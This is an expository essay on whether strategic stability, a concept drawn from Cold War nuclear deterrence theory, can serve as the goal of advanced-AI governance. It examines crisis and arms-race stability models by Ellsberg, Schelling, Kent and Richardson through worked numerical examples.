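# Strategic stability as a goal for the governance of advanced AI

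## What strategic stability means and why it is proposed as a goal for AI governance

Strategic stability is a concept from nuclear deterrence theory. In its narrow sense, it is a condition in which rival powers have no incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. People also use the phrase more loosely for any relationship between powers that is unlikely to end in war. American strategists developed the idea during the 1950s, and from the early 1960s it was the main rationale for nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Research institutes and writers on AI have since taken it up. They worry that competition over advanced AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the balance of power between states, could push those states into war. Some of them hope that rivals who will never agree on what a good future looks like could still agree to avoid war.

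### Deterrence and two missile forces

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear powers, that response is retaliation, and the threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. A first strike aims to disarm the other side by destroying its nuclear weapons before it can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. When both sides have this capability, each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability.

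An invented example shows why the survival of weapons matters more than their number. Two states have 100 missiles each, all on open launch pads. Each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a pad. The side that fires first uses 67 missiles to destroy all 100 of its rival's, and keeps 33 with which to threaten the rival's cities. This is dangerous even if neither government wants a war, because each knows that the other can make the same calculation. If both sides move 40 of their missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, a first strike still destroys the 60 on land, but 40 missiles with 120 warheads survive, easily enough to ruin the attacker's cities. Both states still have 100 missiles, but neither now has a reason to strike first.

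### From Brodie and Borden to Schelling

Strategic stability has no single originator. Michael Gerson's history of the concept, in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson 2013), begins with two American books from 1946 that drew opposite lessons from the atomic bomb. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie argued that the bomb mainly threatened cities, that no victory was worth the retaliation that would follow, and that the task was therefore to avert war by being able to retaliate in kind. In *There Will Be No Time*, William Borden argued that nuclear war was almost inevitable. He expected the two sides to attack each other's air bases, and thought the side that destroyed the other's bombers by surprise would win. He saw no point in wasting that surprise on cities, which could be attacked later. Borden had described the problem that a surprise attack can destroy a country's forces, and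 Brodie had described the remedy, which is retaliation that the enemy cannot prevent.

For most of the next decade, American officials worried only about the exposure of their own bombers. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, but officials still feared that a Soviet surprise attack could wipe out the lead. The idea of strategic stability came from asking how the same exposure affected the Soviet side. President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955, under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air, was already based on the idea that Americans were safer if Moscow could see that no American attack was coming. The Soviet government refused, arguing that the photographs would help an attacker.

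In January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research institute RAND, brought the two-sided problem to a wide public in a paragraph near the end of his article "The Delicate Balance of Terror". If each side can destroy the other's retaliatory forces by striking first, he wrote, the two are like gunfighters in a Western, for whom drawing first is the only reasonable hope of survival. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this paragraph into a theory of how two governments that both preferred peace might still end up in a nuclear war. He argued that one side may attack pre-emptively because it believes the other is about to attack, and the other may be about to attack because it believes the same of the first. By his test, a balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first, whether or not their arsenals are equal.

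Schelling sorted weapons into "good" and "bad" by the same test. A good weapon can hurt people but cannot damage the other side's strategic forces. A bad weapon can destroy those forces, which gives its owner a reason to strike first. On this reasoning, each side's population has to stay vulnerable while its weapons have to be safe. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalled Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, telling the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets building retaliatory forces that the United States could not destroy. When some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, McNamara replied that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed themselves open to attack.

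### How much the word covers

People have disagreed about the scope of strategic stability for as long as governments have tried to achieve it. In November 1958 American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva to discuss how to reduce the danger of surprise attack. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of weapons inspection, while the Soviets wanted to include cuts in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany, because they saw those troops and weapons as among the sources of tension. The conference ended after five weeks with no result.

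The same uncertainty about scope runs through present usage. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the talks on the New START arms treaty, distinguished three senses of "strategic stability", which Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports:

- most narrowly, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and of incentives to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability);
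- more broadly, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- most broadly, a regional or global environment in which states have peaceful and harmonious relations.

A relationship can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. Two nuclear powers with well-hidden submarines could fight a border war with rifles and artillery and remain stable in the narrowest sense throughout. Powers whose missiles are exposed to attack lack that kind of stability, but they might never fight because no crisis happens to arise. Harmonious relations are much harder to achieve than either the narrowest kind of stability or the absence of war.

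PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes the narrowest of these senses as its baseline and notes how closely it follows a joint US-Soviet statement. Acton's definition is narrower still. Warner counts any motive for using nuclear weapons first as an instability, whereas Acton counts only the fear that the other side is about to use them, a restriction he defends as clearer. He grants that wars have mainly political causes, but argues that when relations have already broken down, for whatever reason, it is highly desirable that neither side feel driven to strike first by fear that the other will. *Strengthening Strategic Stability with Russia*, by Chivvis, Radin and colleagues, instead uses the phrase for the probability of a strategic nuclear exchange. This is a different kind of quantity, because a thaw in political relations could lower that probability without changing where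 missiles are deployed or what incentives would operate in a crisis.

### Stability as a stated aim in work on AI

Organisations that work on AI now name stability among their aims, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. RAND's *Stability*, a project description from its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, aims to "promote stability on the path to AGI futures". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-level cognitive abilities.) The project studies how competition to develop advanced AI affects crises and strategic stability, including between the United States and China, and how to avoid "catastrophic instability" along the way. It also looks for strategies to prevent great-power conflict over advanced AI, a goal closer to Warner's second sense of stability than to the first.

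On 10 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a non-profit organisation in California, announced a Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability. The center aims to shape technology into "a force for stability" and to "forge common cause" against its gravest risks, according to the institute's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies*. Its listed projects are mostly nuclear: the use of AI in nuclear command systems, a crisis communications network, and training in AI and nuclear policy. The institute's initiative on self-improving AI belongs to a separate programme. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, had earlier announced a project on "artificial intelligence safety and stability". That project also started from the military uses of AI and the harm that competition in them might do to "mutual stability".

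The term "strategic stability" is used in two kinds of work on AI. The first examines how AI affects the stability of nuclear deterrence, and the original concept applies directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for instance, argues that the more confident states are of their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they should be to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear domain. The second examines whether competition over advanced AI is itself stable, which requires specifying what corresponds to nuclear missiles in that competition. Proposals to make stability a general goal for AI governance are of this second kind, so the nuclear work supports them less than the shared term suggests.

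### Two senses of "value-neutral"

Stability is appealing partly because it looks neutral. But "neutral" can mean two things, and arguments for stability tend to use both meanings without distinguishing them.

A goal is value-free if people can state and measure it without judging what is good. It is neutral between rival values if people with opposed values can each accept it. A goal can have one property without the other. "Baptise as many people as possible" is value-free, because a clerk with no religion could count the baptisms, but rival faiths could hardly agree on it. The rule against cruel treatment of prisoners of war is neutral but not value-free, since enemies with opposed values have signed up to it but nobody can apply it without judging what is cruel.

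Schelling's test for a stable balance may have the first property, since an engineer could in principle work out whether one force can disarm another without judging which side deserves to win. President George H. W. Bush pointed to the second property when he sent the START treaty to the Senate in 1991, writing that the two superpowers had a common interest in strategic stability "despite significant political differences".

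### The argument for stability as the goal

No single text seems to make the full case for putting stability at the centre of AI governance. The argument below combines claims from different people, none of whom should be held responsible for all of it.

1. States and people disagree about which outcomes are good, so the governance of advanced AI needs a goal that they can share.
2. Stability is a matter of incentives. Whether a relationship is stable does not depend on how good the resulting world is.
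3. War planners and peace researchers, who share little else, both accept stability as a goal.
4. The concept carries over from nuclear weapons to advanced AI.
5. One can specify stability without contestable value judgements.

Therefore governance should aim at stability in place of good outcomes.

The nuclear record gives some support to the idea that rivals need a goal they can share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, describes a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues of two attempts at nuclear control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once the superpowers were vulnerable to each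 other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a shared understanding of "AI stability", which implies that they do not have one yet.

Eric Drexler, a writer on technology and strategy, describes a goal close to this. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he imagines an equilibrium in which the great powers keep their autonomy and their unresolved conflicts no longer threaten human survival. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he presents the great powers as choosing between defensive stability and domination. But he argues that under deep uncertainty about what AI will make possible, a state arming itself to deter looks in practice just like one arming itself to dominate.

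The claim about incentives (premise 2) is most plausible for stability in the narrow sense. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* argues that stability rests on a calculation of raw interest that ought to persuade even a ruthless aggressor, without requiring good faith. Similarly, Gerson points out in Colby and Gerson that the early strategists assumed Soviet leaders would respond to vulnerability as Americans would. They had almost no evidence for this, and American officials were describing those leaders as expansionist ideologues at the time. Their inference may have been right, but the relevant Soviet archives were still closed when Gerson wrote. The premise plainly fails for the broadest of Warner's senses, because "peaceful and harmonious relations" already describes a good outcome.

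The claim that planners and peace researchers agree is an empirical one. The US Navy of the late 1950s and the academic arms controllers around Schelling did arrive at much the same reasoning. But the Navy made its case partly to get money for its missile submarines, the weapons this reasoning favoured, and arms controllers are not the same people as peace researchers.

Hatz surveys critics who object to extending the nuclear concept to AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands, whereas a nuclear weapon is a specific military object. She replies that the nuclear precedent can still supply concepts for describing strategic dynamics, including dynamics that differ from the nuclear ones. That is a fair defence of borrowing the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that advanced AI has a counterpart to the second strike, which premise 4 requires. Gavin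 (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, also has doubts about strategic stability in its original nuclear setting. He observes that analysts increasingly judge AI by whether it helps or harms stability, and he doubts whether stability is the best ambition for American policy.

The distinction between the two senses of neutrality matters most to the argument. Premises 1 and 3 concern neutrality between rival values. Premise 5 concerns being value-free, and premise 2 is the main reason for believing it. If stability cannot be specified without a value judgement, for example about how much damage counts as unacceptable, then premise 5 is false. But rivals might all make the same judgement, and stability could still serve as their common goal. It would be worse for the argument if a government rejected stability as a goal even under a value-free definition. A government might do so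 if it expects to win the race for advanced AI and sees no reason to preserve its rivals' power to hurt it.

The five premises also do not establish the conclusion. A diplomat could accept all of them and still treat stability as one aim among several, alongside prosperity or human rights. Concluding that governance should pursue stability "in place of good outcomes" requires a further premise, that governance may pursue only goals that rivals share. That premise is itself a view about what governance ought to do.

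## Crisis stability and arms race stability as formal conditions

Strategists have expressed the incentives to strike and to arm as formulas, so we can test the second premise of the argument for stability, that stability depends on incentives and not on how good the resulting world is. Crisis stability concerns a single decision made under fear, while arms race stability concerns how two arsenals grow over years, so the two need different mathematics.

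### The threshold for striking first

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the choice facing each superpower to "strike" or "wait". Ellsberg was then an economist at RAND. A government that strikes gets the outcome of an all-out surprise attack on its rival. A government that waits gets peace (or at least no all-out war) if the rival also waits, and absorbs a first strike if the rival attacks. Ellsberg expressed the value of each outcome as a utility, a number that reflects how much the decision-maker wants that outcome when weighing gambles. He then asked how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking became the better choice, and called this threshold the critical risk:

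critical risk = (peace − striking first) ÷ (peace − absorbing a first strike)

The formula is easier to follow with invented losses in place of utilities. Suppose a state loses 0 if there is peace, 40 if it strikes first, because the rival retaliates with whatever survives, and 100 if it absorbs a first strike. Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival will strike. The expected loss from waiting is 100p, while the loss from striking is 40 whatever the rival was planning. Striking first is therefore better for the state if p exceeds 0.40. So a government that would much prefer peace, and that thinks an attack is less likely than not, could still have a reason to start a nuclear war.

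Now suppose both sides hide their missiles. A state that strikes first loses 50, because more of the rival's weapons survive to retaliate. A state that is struck first loses only 60, because it keeps forces with which to deter further attacks. The threshold rises to 50/60, or 0.83. Both sides' protection contributes to this rise. If only the state itself had hidden its missiles (losses of 40 and 60), its threshold would be 0.67, and if only the rival had done so (50 and 100), it would be 0.50. A first strike is less tempting when the rival's missiles are safer, as McNamara told the senators who wanted a vulnerable enemy.

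Now suppose that the missiles are in the open again but the state dislikes the status quo, so that peace means a loss of 20. Striking is then the better choice once p exceeds (40 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.25. The threshold was 0.40 when the missiles were equally exposed but peace involved no loss. Ellsberg listed several things that could lower the value of peace to the Soviet Union, including losses in a limited war, a shift in alliances, uprisings at home and rivalry with a third country.

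The table gives the threshold for three levels of discontent.

| Cost of peace | Exposed forces (striking 40, absorbing 100) | Protected forces (striking 50, absorbing 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.50 |

When peace means a loss of 40 and forces are exposed, the state does no worse by striking, even if it is sure that its rival never will. Acton's definition of stability would exclude this case because it counts only the fear of an enemy strike. Ellsberg included it and warned against assuming that governments would prefer peace to striking first. He cited Wohlstetter's observation that American forces might be so exposed that their retaliation would do less damage than the Russians had suffered in past wars. A preventive attack by a state that expects to be weaker later follows a similar logic.

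Protection makes the parties' attitude to peace matter less. At the extreme, if striking first is exactly as bad for a state as absorbing a first strike, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the threshold is 1. The state would then have no reason to strike even if it were certain of an attack, however much it disliked the peace, as long as it disliked war more. Ellsberg thought that submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and hardened or mobile missiles moved the superpowers towards this extreme. At that extreme, the premise that stability doesn't depend on how good the world is comes close to being true. In all other cases, stability depends partly on how good the parties themselves find the world.

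The other two costs also reflect what a government cares about, so the 40 for striking first is not a count of the dead. A dictator who cares mainly about his own survival, and who expects a weakened rival's retaliation to miss his bunker, might put that cost at 10. If he still put the cost of absorbing a first strike at 100, his threshold would be 0.10.

Ellsberg used his scheme to show how easily planners can go wrong by looking at only one of these numbers. He considered a proposal to deter a Soviet attack by basing more American missiles in Europe, at fixed, unprotected sites. Because the Soviets could easily destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, the missiles would add little to American retaliation. They would, however, greatly strengthen an American first strike, and so increase what the Soviets stood to lose by waiting. If the Soviet loss from striking first rises from 40 to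 42 while the loss from absorbing a strike rises from 100 to 130, the Soviet threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The American threshold falls too, because an American first strike has become more effective, and Soviet leaders who notice this have more reason to expect one. Ellsberg claimed only that the scheme was useful for raising questions and for preliminary tests of other people's answers.

### Where the fear comes from

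Ellsberg's threshold takes p, the rival's chance of attacking, as given, but that chance depends on the rival's own fear of being attacked. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this mutual fear could drive two rational players into war. He compared them to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night and would both be glad for the burglar to leave quietly.

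*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980) sets out the model at length. Each player values peace at 1 and a simultaneous attack at 0. A successful surprise attack is worth w to the attacker and −w to the victim, where w is between 0 and 1. Each player also has some fixed chance P of attacking for no good reason. A player who waits can expect (1 − P) − Pw, because the other either leaves him in peace or surprises him. A player who attacks can expect (1 − P)w, because he either achieves surprise or runs into an attack already under way. The Pw terms cancel, so waiting is better exactly when P is less than 1 − w.

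If w is 0.5, each player can tolerate a chance of up to 0.5 that the other will attack irrationally. (Ellsberg's formula would put the limit at a third, because he assumes that a first strike works equally well whatever the rival is doing.) If P is 0.2 for both players, they both wait. If P is 0.8 for both, they both attack, though each would do better under a binding agreement not to. If one player is steady, with a P of 0.2, and the other is erratic, with a P of 0.6, the steady player attacks in self-defence. The erratic player expects this and attacks as well, so both end up with nothing.

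The steady player would be better off in this case if he could not attack by surprise. He would then gain nothing by attacking, so he would wait, and the erratic player would no longer have a reason to pre-empt him. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

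The model did not produce the spiral of fear Schelling had set out to explain. If both players know both values of P, either the risk of irrational attack is large enough on its own to make someone strike, or neither player strikes deliberately and neither needs to worry about what the other fears that he fears. Extending the game over many turns, each representing another round of "he thinks that I think", made no difference as long as the total risk stayed the same.

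Schelling recovered the spiral by having each player decide how many false alarms to accept. Real governments depend on warning systems that can mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber. At a given level of spending, a system that misses fewer attacks will produce more false alarms. A government that comes to fear attack will rationally accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival, now at greater risk, has to accept more false alarms too. Depending on the numbers, the result is "stable or explosive".

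Suppose each side has a basic 2% chance of attacking in a given year, and its warning rules add half the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. The two chances settle at 4% each. If the rules add nine-tenths instead, they settle at 20% each. If the rules add more than the other side's whole chance, the two chances never settle and both climb towards certainty. A relationship at 20% is as stable as one at 4% in the sense that neither is getting worse, but each side is five times as likely to attack.

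### The Kent-Thaler index

Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general working at RAND, wanted to compare real forces by how much they would tempt either side to strike first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defined first-strike stability as the condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Kent regarded this as one part of crisis stability and thought the other parts, such as stress, false information and misread intentions, were impossible to quantify. The following year, he and Thaler expressed first-strike stability as a single number in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

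Kent explained the index in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. He first gave each side a cost for any nuclear exchange:

C = D(own) + λ × (1 − D(rival))

D is the share of a country's assets that the exchange destroys. Kent counted the population, war industries, national leadership and forces for use abroad among these assets. The second term is the share of the rival's assets that the country fails to destroy, multiplied by λ, which sets how much this share matters compared with damage at home. Kent set λ at 0.3 because he assumed each side would care more about limiting its own losses than about inflicting losses on the other, though he noted that the method would work with any preference. If each side destroys 70% of the other's assets, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

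Each side's cost of going first is then divided by its cost of going second, and the index is the product of the two ratios:

index = (C(first) ÷ C(second)) for the United States × (C(first) ÷ C(second)) for the Soviet Union

The index is 1 when neither side does better by going first, and 0 when at least one side could go first without losing anything.

Two hypothetical pairs of identical forces illustrate the effect of the weight. In the first pair, both sides have large arsenals, and the side that strikes first suffers 40% damage while the other suffers 80%. In the second, both have small arsenals, and the figures are 5% and 10%.

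| Damage to first striker / to the other side | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 80% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 5% / 10% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

If the two governments care only about their own losses, both pairs of arsenals have the same index, because striking first halves the damage in either case. Kent's weight barely changes the index for the large arsenals but makes the small ones look much more stable. Neither side can destroy much of the other with a small arsenal, so both receive a large penalty for damage not done, whichever strikes first, and that penalty far outweighs the advantage of going first. Whether small arsenals look dangerous or fairly safe therefore depends on how much the analyst thinks governments want to hurt each other.

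Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, found a similar pattern in a related model at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The weight made little difference for forces of 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, but more for smaller forces and for single-warhead missiles. Canavan called the two kinds of damage "incommensurate", since they fall on different parties, and said that theoreticians had only partly succeeded in combining them. American analysts mostly used the ratio or difference between the costs of striking first and second as their index. Some Russian analysts used only the cost of striking second, and their results could differ strongly from the American ones.

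Kent's index also has no term for how much each side values peace. Two governments that detest the status quo get the same index as two contented ones with the same weapons, although in Ellsberg's scheme the first pair would have lower thresholds for striking. Kent reasoned that planners can at least make sure that their weapons are not what turns a crisis into a war. That is sensible for someone choosing between missile programmes, but it means that the index omits part of each side's incentive to strike.

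The index still produced useful results. In Kent's account, the superpower forces of the 1980s were fairly stable, contrary to some claims at the time. He also found that putting forces on alert in a crisis, by sending submarines to sea or missiles out of their garrisons, made a first strike less attractive, although most people assume the opposite. Forces that were always hard to find were better still, because leaders did not have to do anything in a crisis. He and his colleagues even found, but decided not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on arms treaties would be stabilising, because a rival cannot target missiles that it knows exist but cannot locate.

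### Richardson's equations and arms race stability

None of this says whether the two sides will go on building weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist whom peace researchers count among their founders, modelled that process with a pair of equations. Let x and y be the armaments of two states:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states add to their arms. Each state builds faster the more arms its rival has, and k and l measure the strength of this reaction. Each builds more slowly the more it already has, because arms are expensive and people grow tired of paying for them, and a and b measure this slowing effect. The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival. The arsenals settle at a fixed level if ab is greater than kl, which means that the slowing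 effect of expense is stronger than the reaction to the rival.

If two identical states have a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, each settles at 20 units of armaments when k and l are both 0.5, and at 100 when they are both 0.9. When they are both 1.1, the two arsenals grow without limit. The table shows each state's arms if both start with none and the rates are yearly.

| Reaction to the rival (k = l) | After 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run |
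|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 18.4 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 39.3 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 64.9 | no limit |

The first two cases are both stable, so the condition does not favor 20 over 100. A citizen of either state would probably prefer 20, since arsenals of 100 cost five times as much and would be far more destructive if peace failed. The condition would also be hard to apply in practice. After one year, the arsenals in the race that will stop at 100 and the race that will never stop differ by about 10%, and errors in estimating a rival's arsenal could easily be larger than that.

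The grievances g and h do not appear in the stability condition. If both states halve their grievances, the two stable cases settle at 10 and 50, but the unstable case still grows without limit. This supports the premise about incentives more than the crisis models do, because two states can resent each other deeply and still have a stable arms balance. What people want still affects stability through the other constants. If taxpayers in both states objected less to military spending, so that a and b fell from 1 to 0.85, the race that would have stopped at 100 would no longer stop. Poverty could have the opposite effect, making a balance stable because neither population can afford more weapons.

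Richardson's equations also describe habits of reaction, which are not quite the same as incentives. He thought they described what people would do if they didn't stop to think. A government that foresaw its rival's response might decide not to build more weapons, and the equations cannot represent that decision. They therefore test whether states have a reason to keep arming less well than Ellsberg's formula tests whether states have a reason to strike.

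### Gains on one measure and losses on another

One kind of stability can weaken another. The best-known case is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides' nuclear forces are so secure that neither would start a nuclear war, neither can credibly threaten one over a small provocation. Each may therefore feel freer to fight a conventional war.

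Suppose a state could gain something worth 5 from a limited attack on its neighbour. With exposed nuclear forces on both sides, it thinks there is a 10% chance that the fighting would escalate to a nuclear war, which it would count as a loss of 100. The expected loss of 10 outweighs the gain, so it holds back. With protected forces, the chance of escalation falls to 2% and the loss from nuclear war to 60. The expected loss is now 1.2, so the state attacks. In this example, protecting the forces leads to a conventional war and a 2% risk of nuclear war, both of which the state would otherwise have avoided by holding back. The example does not show that exposed forces are safer overall, because they would create other dangers in any crisis that began for a different reason.

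Many of those who shaped Cold War policy expected the opposite. Payne (2021) writes that under the doctrine of that period, people expected mutual vulnerability to deter large conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, because a conventional attack could escalate. The disagreement is about how much risk of escalation remains once forces are secure, and how bad leaders think nuclear war would be. If the state in the example valued the loss from nuclear war at 1,000, even a 2% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 20, and the state would not attack.

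The same conflict affected American alliances. The United States tried to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by making Moscow believe that an invasion could escalate beyond anyone's control. Kent acknowledged in the RAND memoir that first-strike stability worked against this, because it relieved the pressure on both sides to strike first in a deep crisis. He thought policymakers had to trade off the two aims.

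Arms cuts shrink an arms race almost by definition, and fewer weapons would do less damage if war came. But Schelling pointed out that a treaty may need to allow more missiles to guard against surprise attack. Suppose each state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If each side has 200, the attacker can fire once at every missile and expect to leave only 100. If each side has 400, the attacker would have to fire twice at every missile to leave 100, which would take 800 missiles, twice as many as it has. Cutting both arsenals from 400 to 200 would make a disarming first strike almost feasible.

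Kent and colleagues also concluded that reducing the number of weapons alone would do little for first-strike stability and might make it worse, because the type and basing of the weapons mattered more. A treaty that cut the number of missile submarines without keeping a larger share of them at sea, or that banned mobile missiles, would remove the weapons that were hardest to destroy. In Canavan's model, by contrast, cuts helped when missiles carried three warheads each. At around 900 missiles a side, the stability index for these forces was about half that for single-warhead missiles, but at 100 a side it was within about 10%. He attributed this to attackers aiming fewer of their warheads at missiles. The model's weight on damage not done may also have contributed, since it tends to raise the index for small forces.

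The effect of missile defence depends on how strong it is. A state that could block every incoming warhead would be safe whoever struck first. A weaker defence might stop only a weakened retaliation by forces that had already suffered a first strike. Kent called this "conditional survival", because the state survives only if it strikes first.

In one of his illustrations, equal defences give the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike first. Each superpower can stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first with 5,000 warheads accurate enough to destroy missile silos, 1,200 get through. The United States has 3,800 warheads left to retaliate with, and the Soviet defence stops them all. If the United States strikes first, it has only 1,500 warheads that accurate, and the Soviet defence stops those too. The Soviet Union then retaliates with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 get through.

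Kent calculated the index for many combinations of defences. It was high when neither side had any defences and when both had very strong ones, but between these extremes it fell into what he called a "sinkhole" of instability. He recalls showing the chart to a senior official in President Reagan's missile defence programme, who put his finger near the lowest point and said, "This is where we want to be." Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide defence by either superpower, in competition with the other's missiles, would generally erode first-strike stability.

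The index was also high when only one side had a strong defence. The defended side would suffer little whether it struck first or second, and the undefended side would suffer terribly either way, so neither had much reason to rush to strike. By this measure, the complete domination of one country by another is stable. It would probably not have arms race stability, because the undefended side would have a strong reason to build more missiles. In the RAND memoir, Kent reports that only mutual assured destruction and mutual assured survival could offer both kinds of stability. Ruling out domination therefore requires both measures, and even then works only if the weaker side can still build up its forces.

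These models all assume two powers. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies when there are three nuclear peers, since any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. He recommends that the United States build more offensive strike options and missile defences. The first part of his argument has some force even if no two powers combine. If a state thinks each of its two rivals has an independent 25% chance of attacking, it should expect a 44% chance that at least one will, which is above the threshold of 0.40 in the first example. His recommendation is more doubtful, because offensive options and moderate defences lowered stability in Kent's calculations. But those calculations described the superpowers of the 1980s, so they don't show what would happen among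 three powers.

### Equal stability in unequal worlds

Once someone supplies the costs and probabilities, the formulas determine whether a state has a reason to strike or whether an arms race will stop. This is an advantage over arguing about whether a weapon feels threatening. The formulas also make the premise about incentives more exact, because two worlds can be equally stable while one is much worse to live in.

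In the second version of the crisis example, where both sides hide their missiles, peace carried a loss of 0 and the threshold was 0.83. A state that assigns a loss of 40 to peace, 90 to striking first and 100 to absorbing a first strike has the same threshold, 50/60. Unlike the first state, which is content, this one hates its peace, perhaps because a stronger neighbour dictates its laws, and refrains from striking only because war would be far worse. The premise is therefore right in the sense that stability does not depend on how good the world is. But nobody can calculate either threshold without knowing how bad each government thinks its peace is. This does not settle whether stability is a value-laden goal, since an analyst can report a government's preferences without sharing them.

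The formulas also don't specify how much of one kind of stability is worth giving up for another, so two governments could agree on every number in these models and still disagree about what to build. Someone who wants to protect missile forces has to decide how much additional risk of conventional war to accept, while someone who wants to cut them has to weigh a smaller catastrophe against a possibly greater temptation to strike first.

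## Do war planners and peace researchers accept the same goal?

The third premise of the argument for stability is that war planners and peace researchers both accept it as a goal. Whether this is true depends on what accepting it requires. Someone can agree that no state should have a reason to strike first and still reject the usual way of achieving this, which is to leave both populations open to retaliation. Someone else can accept mutual vulnerability for now but plan to replace it with something they think is better, such as superiority over the rival or a world without nuclear weapons. If stability is to be the central aim of governance, people have to choose it at least sometimes over other things they want.

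### Planners who adopted stability

Schelling and Morton Halperin, a political scientist who later worked in the Pentagon, made the case in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The first chapter opens with the concern that strategic weapons might give an enormous advantage to whichever side started a war. The book defines arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. Copies reached members of the incoming Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

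Much of the policy that followed needed no Soviet agreement. Schelling lists the steps in his foreword to Colby and Gerson: the United States kept some of its bombers in the air, gave up missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and relied on missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. A planner who cared only about his own country could have approved all of this, because it protected American weapons. A planner would find it harder to welcome the safety of the enemy's weapons, as McNamara did before the Senate. McNamara still held this view in 1987, when former defence secretaries met in Atlanta and he advised the next president to press for arms agreements that would increase crisis stability. Hermann's *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* describes this as a repeated theme of the meeting.

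Official American texts use the same language. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, most of them attached to policies such as putting fewer warheads on each land-based missile. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, Paul Nitze, who served on the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, described its three objectives as equality between the two forces, limits that would help maintain crisis stability, and a basis for reducing the arms competition.

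But official texts are weak evidence of what officials wanted. President Nixon signed the first SALT agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, and arms controllers regard both as landmark achievements for strategic stability. Declassified records cited in Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* show that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the central argument for strategic stability. After signing them, the United States spent heavily on more accurate missiles and other weapons suited to destroying Soviet forces.

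Schelling did not always put stability first either. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo from Schelling advising him on how to use nuclear weapons if Soviet-bloc forces moved against West Berlin. Schelling doubted that the Soviets would believe a threat of all-out war. Rather than use nuclear weapons to win a battle, he wanted to use them to raise the risk of general war until the Soviets backed down, if necessary with a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, saw that this could escalate. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to take the advantages of a full first strike.

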